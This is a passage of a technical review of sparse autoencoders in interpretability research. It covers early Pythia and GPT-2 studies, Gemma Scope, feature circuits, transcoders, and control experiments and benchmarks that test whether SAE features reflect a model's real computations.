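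The example of superposition from the first section had two neurons and three features, with directions $\mathbf{f}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{f}_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $\mathbf{f}_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Suppose an SAE has learned these directions and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder. Let $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ be zero and $\alpha$ be 0.1. If the activations are $(2, 0)$, their dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into $\mathbf{c} = (2, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $2\mathbf{f}_1 = (2, 0)$. The reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is only the penalty, $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$.

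Other combinations of features can reconstruct the same activations. Since $\mathbf{f}_2 + \mathbf{f}_3 = (-1, 0)$, the sum $3\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2 + \mathbf{f}_3$ also equals $(2, 0)$. But its feature activations add up to 5, so the penalty gives it a loss of 0.5, which is higher than the loss of the one-feature description.

The SAE has more trouble when two features are present together:

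| Features really present | $\mathbf{x}$ | Dot products | $\mathbf{c}$ | $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2, both at 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 |
| Feature 1 at 2, feature 2 at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |

In the last row, the SAE misses feature 2 completely because the overlap with feature 1 cancels feature 2's dot product. With hundreds of dimensions instead of two, this interference is usually far smaller.

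The penalty also pushes an SAE to understate the strength of every active feature. In the one-feature case, lowering the feature activation from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 in squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training favors the lower value. Later designs addressed this problem.

### First tests on Pythia

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took less than an hour on one GPU.

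They scored thousands of features automatically. GPT-4 was given five text fragments on which a feature was strongly active and wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other fragments, and the score was the correlation between the predictions and the real values. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. One of the better descriptions was "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'".

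On average, SAE features scored higher than individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. A later paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), also gives reason to doubt the score itself.

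Cunningham and colleagues then used IOI to test whether the features matter to the model's behaviour. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence that should end in one name, such as "Bob", and on a copy in which that name was "Vanessa". At one layer, they changed selected features in the first run to their values from the second:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

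Here $F$ is the set of features they changed, $c_j$ is a feature's activation on the original sentence, and $\bar{c}_j$ is its activation on the altered one. They chose the features with ACDC and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the "Vanessa" sentence.

At layer 11, moving the predictions a given distance took fewer SAE features than PCA directions, and the edits were smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. However, the sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target, because their reconstructions were less accurate. The SAE features located the information about the name more precisely than PCA could. This is evidence about how the model represents the name, but it does not show how the model selects it.

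Cunningham and colleagues came closer to explaining a computation by studying a feature in the last layer of a Pythia model that is active inside parentheses and predicts the closing parenthesis. They ablated the features in the previous layer one at a time to see which ones it depended on, then repeated this for those features, which gave them a tree of causes leading back through the model. They expected the earlier features to detect situations in which a parenthesis is about to close, such as dates and acronyms. A tree like this shows what the model has detected at each layer, which a circuit of heads does not, but this one has only a few simple steps.

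The dictionaries also lost a good deal of information that evidently mattered to the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means it became as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The method worked less well on MLP layers, where many of the features it learned were never active.

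### Shared dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Gemma

In 2024 Joseph Bloom published SAEs for the residual stream in every layer of GPT-2 small. Each has 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the stream. Every feature has an automatically written label and a public page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of sparse features in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, describes Bloom's SAEs as the de facto reference release.

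Training a full set of SAEs on a larger model was too expensive for most groups outside industry. According to Google DeepMind, work on more modern models had usually covered only the residual stream at a single layer, and much of it used proprietary models that outsiders could not study.

Gemma Scope was meant to remove that obstacle. It has separate SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and it also covers three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, although many probably overlap. Including versions with different levels of sparsity, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Training them took over a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations.

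These SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU in place of ReLU. Each feature has its own threshold $\theta$, which training adjusts:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the encoder produces 2, 0.3 and −1 for three features and every threshold is 0.5, the result is $(2, 0, 0)$. With ReLU, it would be $(2, 0.3, 0)$. The loss also changes:

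$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{c}\|_0$$

Here $\|\mathbf{c}\|_0$ is the number of active features, whatever their strength, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the toy example, a feature activation of 1.95 now incurs the same penalty as one of 2, so understating the activation no longer lowers the loss. However, a count changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training has to use an approximation. Google DeepMind says JumpReLU balances sparsity and accuracy slightly better than other designs. Human raters found its features about as easy to interpret as those of two rival designs.

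With SAEs for every layer, outside researchers could follow features through a model instead of inspecting one layer at a time. Google DeepMind also found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version, judging by how much they worsened the model's predictions. An SAE can therefore remain useful after moderate changes to a model's weights.

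A set of SAEs trained on one model cannot be reused for a new one. When Google replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3, it had to train another set, which it released as Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) says that this release includes both SAEs and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. This is a practical argument for researchers to keep studying the same model, since a set of SAEs is worth training only if enough people will use it.

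Google DeepMind cautioned that researchers had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, and it listed whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts as an open problem. It called the learned directions "latents" to avoid assuming that they match the features the model uses. A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which already gave some reason for doubt. Later control experiments and benchmarks gave further reasons.

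### Days and months in a circle

Researchers usually assume that a feature is a single direction and varies only in strength. The days of the week do not fit this assumption well because they form a cycle, and no order along a line can put every day next to both its neighbours. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to look for features that need two or more dimensions.

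The researchers defined a feature as reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and separate directions for different dog breeds an example of parts that are never active together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible. Real features only approximate these conditions, so the researchers scored each candidate by how closely it met them.

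An SAE doesn't look for circles, but it should leave a trace of them. If it used only two directions to describe a circle, both would have to be active for most points, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. It is cheaper to learn many similar directions that cover the circle between them. Engels and colleagues therefore searched for groups of similar directions:

1. Group the directions in the dictionary by cosine similarity.
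2. For each group, reconstruct the model's activations from that group's features alone.
3. Use PCA to find the dimensions in which the reconstructions vary most, then look for shapes or calculate the scores for irreducibility.

They applied this to GPT-2 small with Bloom's SAEs and found three striking groups in layer 7. The days of the week lie in order around a circle in one group, the months in another, and the years of the twentieth century in the third. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility.

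The SAEs found the first two circles in GPT-2 small, but the model hardly seems to use them for calendar arithmetic. It correctly completed 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", while guessing a day at random would get about 7 right. On the equivalent task with months, it got 10 of 144 right, compared with 12 expected by chance.

Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, could do the tasks. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions correctly. In both models, the researchers found a circle for the starting day or month. They replaced the model's position on the circle with that of another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer, so both models evidently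 use the information in the circle.

In Mistral, the researchers compared two ways of finding the weekday circle at layer 8, one using SAE features and the other using a probe fitted directly to activations on the task. They measured the original answer's logit minus the new answer's, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the SAE circle had a slightly weaker effect than the probe circle (−2.01 against −2.58). When the researchers used the same two circles at layer 6 without refitting them, the SAE circle still worked (−2.32), but the probe circle had almost no effect (0.03). This is some evidence, from a single task, that the SAE found a direction the model keeps from layer to layer.

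*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that when Llama adds days or months, it represents the intermediate sum in base 10, even though weeks have seven days and years have twelve months. On this account, the model would work out "five months from February" as $2 + 5 = 7$ and then convert 7 to July. The circle would hold an input to the calculation, but the model would not add by rotating around it.

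Engels and colleagues had also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and reported mainly on Llama. Times of day shifted the representation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

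Gupta and colleagues then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved its activations along the circle towards the next or previous day, which hardly changed the hour it predicted. Moving the activations the same distance in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one or two hours. They also found that ordinary text produces activations close to the points for the seven days rather than in the gaps between them. The model's later layers responded little to small changes near a day and much more to those between days. The circle is best understood as seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

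Both sides of the argument about old models can cite the weekday circle. Researchers found it in GPT-2 small with a public tool, showed that larger models use it, and two years later corrected what they had said about it. They still only partly understand the mechanism, and most of what they know comes from newer models that can do the task.

### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues combined SAEs with circuit search. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, and then treated the features as parts of the model. Because an SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, they wrote each activation vector as

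$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the part that the SAE misses, and let $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ appear in the circuit as a part of its own. This keeps the model's behaviour exactly as it was, but whatever passes through $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ remains unexplained. To find the features that mattered, they used attribution patching with integrated gradients.

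They tested this on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the verb must agree with "athlete" even though "managers" is closer. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The researchers warned that this comparison is unfair, since one error term can carry far more information than one neuron. When they removed the error terms for the residual stream, performance fell sharply.

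They examined one circuit closely, for sentences like the one about the athlete, and found two routes to the verb:

- Features in the early layers detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote verb forms that match.
- Other features detect where the clause about the managers begins and ends, and help to carry the subject's number past it to the point where the verb is due.

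This short account describes a computation, because it covers what the model detects, what it moves and what it does with the result. The researchers used a strict cut-off to keep the number of features small enough to interpret by hand. This left a circuit of 86 parts that reproduces only about a fifth of the model's performance (a faithfulness of 0.21). They could get much higher faithfulness with more features, but someone would have to interpret them all.

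Marks and colleagues then used features to change a model's behaviour. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier trained on such data can learn gender instead of profession and still look perfect. Their remedy, called SHIFT, does not need any biographies of female professors or male nurses:

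1. Find the circuit of features that the classifier relies on. Here it had 67 features.
2. Look at the text on which each feature is active and decide whether it is relevant to the job. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant, such as features that promote words associated with women.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, train the classifier a little more on the same data.

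They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, 50% accuracy on gender means that the classifier's answers no longer predict gender. The worst group is the one of the four that the classifier got wrong most often.

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
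|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing, an existing method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With further training, SHIFT did nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. The researchers could not use SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret hardly any of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, the classifier still relied heavily on gender.

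SHIFT is among the clearest practical successes on these old models, but it required only fairly shallow knowledge of the model. To remove the unwanted cue, the researchers had to know which features represented gender and that the classifier depended on them, but not how Pythia infers anybody's gender. Gender is also easy to recognise in text, and the researchers knew it was the unwanted cue because they had designed the data. A subtler cue might be harder to notice among 67 features.

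They also automated the whole process and published circuits for thousands of behaviours that an algorithm picked from ordinary text. In one, Pythia-70M predicts "4" when "A3" has appeared earlier and the text now reaches another "A". One feature detects the repeated "A" and copies information from the "3", and another turns that information into the next number. The researchers considered such circuits useful but said evaluating them was an open problem. Google DeepMind said Gemma Scope might make it possible to extend the method to larger models.

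### Transcoders and greater-than

An SAE trained on the output of an MLP layer identifies features in that output, but the neurons that produced them remain as hard to interpret as before. A transcoder instead learns to predict the layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. Each feature responds to a particular condition in the input and has a fixed effect on the output, so the transcoder approximates the layer's computation in a form that researchers can interpret.

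In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that takes its input from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the input to MLP layer $\ell$, the features in that layer and the predicted output of layer $k$ are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell} + \mathbf{b}^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{k} = \sum_{\ell \le k} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell,k}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$$

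where $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell,k}$ holds the effects of layer $\ell$'s features on layer $k$, and any constant in the decoder is left out. An ordinary transcoder has only the term with $\ell = k$. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the cross-layer version in 2025. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output on a particular prompt.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the method on the greater-than task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 49,152 features for each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in all. They drew the graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely continuations, they took the 16 features with the strongest influence and measured how much each one raised or lowered the logit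 of every possible year. They repeated the measurement for about 100 start years.

Many of the features had to do with large numbers. One, in layer 8, is most active in text full of dates, just before a later year, including one in Roman numerals. But its effect on the output depended little on the start year. It mainly promoted years above 60, whether the war began in 1711 or 1790. Other features were very narrow:

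| Start years on which the feature acts | What it promotes |
|---|---|
| 06 to 14 | years from about 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | years around 11 |
| below 27 | other low years, which is often the wrong answer |
| odd years | even years |
| some years ending in 1 | years ending in 2 |

Surprisingly, the feature that promotes even years is most active in ordinary text just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as after "pros and". Goodfire's researchers suggested that it represents opposition in general and that GPT-2 small treats odd and even as opposites. The evidence for this is limited to a set of examples and one pattern of effects on years.

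Hanna and colleagues had found neurons whose effects depended more clearly on the start year, and they placed the mechanism between memorisation and generalisation. The narrow features look more like memorisation, as if the MLP layers held a separate rule for each small range of years. If so, GPT-2 small compares numbers by combining many such rules with a general preference for later years, and it may have no single mechanism for the comparison.

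It is also possible that the transcoder, rather than GPT-2 small, breaks the task up in this way, since training rewards it for using few features at a time. Goodfire reported a token accuracy of 59% for its transcoder, which presumably means that GPT-2 small often predicts a different token when the transcoder replaces its MLP layers. For the graph, the researchers corrected for this by adding back the transcoder's error on the prompt, which left part of the computation unexplained. They also calculated each feature's effect in isolation, which often did not match the kind of text on which the feature was most active. For instance, the feature that acted only on start year 11 was active before many other small numbers in ordinary text.

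Of the studies on GPT-2 small in this section, Goodfire's comes closest to revealing a computation, but it directly describes only the transcoder's computation. The researchers thought that choosing features over many prompts, as Hanna and colleagues had done with neurons, might remove irrelevant features and give a cleaner circuit. They also examined features only at the last token, so they did not establish how the noun affects the answer, for example whether the model predicts an earlier year for a pilgrimage than for a war.

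## Control experiments and benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Goodfire could not tell whether the narrow features in its greater-than study existed in GPT-2 small or only in the transcoder. The same doubt applies to every sparse autoencoder (SAE), because an SAE produces thousands of features whether or not the model uses them. Since 2024, researchers have run control experiments to test whether SAE features reflect the model, mostly on GPT-2 small, Pythia and Gemma 2, because SAEs for these models take little compute to train or are free to download. They have also compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks.

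### SAEs on random networks

If an SAE's features score as well on a random network as on a trained one, the score cannot show that training produced them. Heap, Lawson and two colleagues ran this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model:

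- the published checkpoint from before the first training step;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original matrix;
- the same, but with the trained matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into tokens left in place;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word looked different every time.

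The noisy version was a check on the scoring, since it leaves nothing consistent for a feature to respond to.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. Using only the description, it then judged whether the words marked in new passages were the ones that activate the feature. The researchers scored its answers by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random networks overlapped, while the noisy version scored close to 0.5. On measures of reconstruction, the random networks also tended to be closer to the trained model than to the noisy one. The trained model's advantage was clearer among the smallest models.

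A random network can have describable features because text itself is sparse, meaning that most words are absent from most passages. Heap and his colleagues suggest that random weights preserve this sparsity or even increase it, and they show with toy models that both are possible. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, but it may just be that word's vector, passed along by untrained weights.

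The researchers therefore measured how many different tokens activate each feature. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. It was usually lower in the random networks, and their features did not become more complex with depth.

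The result from Heap and colleagues discredits the average description score, which was a large part of the early case for SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues had shown that SAE features are easier to describe than other directions in Pythia, but that doesn't show that the model learned those features during training. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. Their result doesn't affect the evidence from SHIFT, because Marks and colleagues tested whether removing features changed a classifier's behaviour.

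### The same data with a different seed

An SAE's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. If SAEs uncover the features a model really uses, changing the seed should hardly affect which features they learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with different seeds on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

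To compare the two SAEs, the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. When they trained seven more SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained from different seeds, shared 30% of their features.

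Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer, often foreign, words. A single SAE will therefore miss some features that another training run would have found.

Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for the older ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest feature activations and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had found more than 90% of features in both runs, but with smaller ReLU SAEs. They also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in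 Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Agreement between two of those SAEs is therefore weak evidence that either has found something in the model.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) gave the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. Many features recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

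The unstable features also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

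Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries on a different part of a different model, so their 75% is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

They also found that unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of the activation space, even though their individual directions differ. Suppose one SAE has three perpendicular features and another has a feature that points equally along all three. Its cosine similarity with each of them is 0.58, so it counts as unmatched, although it lies within the space they span. The circle that represents weekdays in activation space is a natural example, since many sets of directions can cover a circle equally well.

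This is a good defence of SAEs as a description of the space, but a weaker defence of the individual features that researchers label on Neuronpedia or ablate in experiments. As a partial remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most often, and used them to initialise a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

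### Dictionaries of different sizes

The size of an SAE's dictionary also changes the features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE would find canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

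To test for completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added feature duplicated it. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no close match in the smallest SAE, which had 768 features. On text where this feature was active, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, about twice the increase for the larger SAE. The smallest SAE was therefore missing information about the phrase, rather than representing it more coarsely.

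Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn these six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty even though "blue square" is not a basic unit.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to represent each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

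The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. It is itself an SAE, so its parts may be no more basic than the features they came from. The experiment shows that many features can be broken down sensibly, but not that there is a correct place to stop. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They advised researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task, since an SAE can be useful even if its features are not canonical.

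### Feature absorption

A feature can also have a convincing label but fail to activate on some inputs where the label applies. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced this failure to the sparsity penalty. It happens when one property always implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for words that start with S may not activate on it.

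In a toy version, let the direction $(1, 0)$ stand for "starts with S" and $(0, 1)$ for "short". The activations are then $(1, 0)$ for "snake" and $(1, 1)$ for "short". Two dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

| Dictionary | Word | Feature A | Feature B | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B points along (0, 1) | "snake" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B points along (0, 1) | "short" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
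| B points along (0.71, 0.71) | "snake" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B points along (0.71, 0.71) | "short" | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Feature A points along $(1, 0)$ in both dictionaries. In the second, feature B also contains the S direction, so A can be inactive for "short". This lowers the sparsity penalty, whether the penalty depends on the sum of the activations or on the number of active features, so training favours the second dictionary. A researcher who looked only at examples where A is active would conclude that it detects words starting with S and would not notice that it misses "short".

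Chanin and colleagues found this in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects its first letter. Feature 1085, which is active on variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction matches the probe's only about a fifth as well as 6510's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction.

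An ablation confirmed that Gemma uses the S direction in feature 1085. When the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short", removing feature 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other feature. When they first took the S direction out of feature 1085, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

They then measured how common this is across the alphabet:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens on which another feature has absorbed the letter}}{\text{tokens that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

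They counted a token as absorption only if every feature for that letter was inactive and one other feature had by far the largest effect, so the true rate is probably higher. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. A token's first letter is a trivial property, but a feature that seemed to detect deception could have the same kind of gaps.

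Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, proposed a simple remedy. During the SAE's training they replaced 30% of the tokens in the text with "...", so that words and properties occurred together less predictably. They tested it with SAEBench, a benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025 to evaluate SAEs on several measures at once. These are the results with about 20 active features, where higher is better throughout:

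| Measure | Pythia-160M, ordinary | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | Gemma 2 2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from absorption | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| Variance explained | 72.2 | 71.3 | 53.5 | 53.1 |
| Classifying text from a few features | 73.5 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| Ablation that affects only the intended class | 10.2 | 12.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 19.8 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 21.2 |

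Masking reduced absorption most where absorption was highest. With 80 or 160 active features, Gemma's SAEs had little absorption before masking and scored slightly lower after it. The table also shows that a single score is a poor guide to an SAE, since Gemma's SAE was better than Pythia's at avoiding absorption but much worse at confining an ablation to one class.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

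These flaws would matter little in practice if SAEs outperformed other methods at useful tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on detecting a concept in a text and on steering a model so that the concept appears in its answers. It tested two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope features.

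For detection, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts with each concept. The test also included misleading texts that used a related word in another sense, as a text about the animal might for the concept of a computer mouse. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept ($c$), on following the instruction ($i$) and on fluency ($f$), and the researchers combined the ratings by their harmonic mean:

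$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, so a method cannot succeed by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the question.

One of the simplest rivals was difference-in-means. It averages the model's activations on examples with the concept, subtracts the average on examples without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction:

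$$\mathbf{w} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{with}}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{without}})$$

Adding a multiple of a concept's vector $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations steers the model, and the dot product of the activations with $\mathbf{w}$ detects the concept. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. Prompting was best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs trailed difference-in-means at both tasks and were not competitive.

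The competing methods had an advantage over the SAEs because they learned from labelled examples. However, they needed only 144 examples per concept, which GPT-4o-mini could write for less than a cent at the price Wu and colleagues give, so SAEs save very little work when someone already knows which concept to look for.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that the benchmark had mostly exposed bad labels. Even a good feature will steer the model towards the wrong concept if its label is wrong. They relabelled Gemma Scope features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. For each feature, they looked for a tag where the feature was active on posts with the tag and inactive on posts without it. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength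 for each one.

With these labels, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is true, but anyone who wants to control such a model can use that advantage too.

Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but it doesn't directly contradict AxBench. They tested concepts for which they had already found a promising feature, while AxBench drew concepts at random from the existing labels. Their method also needs labelled text, and much of the appeal of SAEs is that they find features without labels.

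*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a similar gap on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. In a benchmark on making the model answer in a chosen language, difference-in-means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the difference.

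### Probes on SAE features

SAEs might still help with classification by giving a probe cleaner inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), and the result depended on what the SAE probe was compared with. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, SAE probes that combined information from every token in a text seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank once ordinary probes could also use all the tokens. Another study of Gemma had favoured SAE classifiers, but its ordinary classifiers used only the last token.

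Google DeepMind, which had used a lot of computing power on Gemma Scope, published its own negative results in March 2025 and made SAE research a lower priority. Narayanaswamy and colleagues say that DeepMind's SAE probes did worse than probes on the model's ordinary activations and failed to generalise to data unlike their training data. On eight datasets chosen to differ from the training data, a masking method developed by Narayanaswamy and colleagues improved SAE probes by about 1.5% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B, but probes on ordinary activations still did better.

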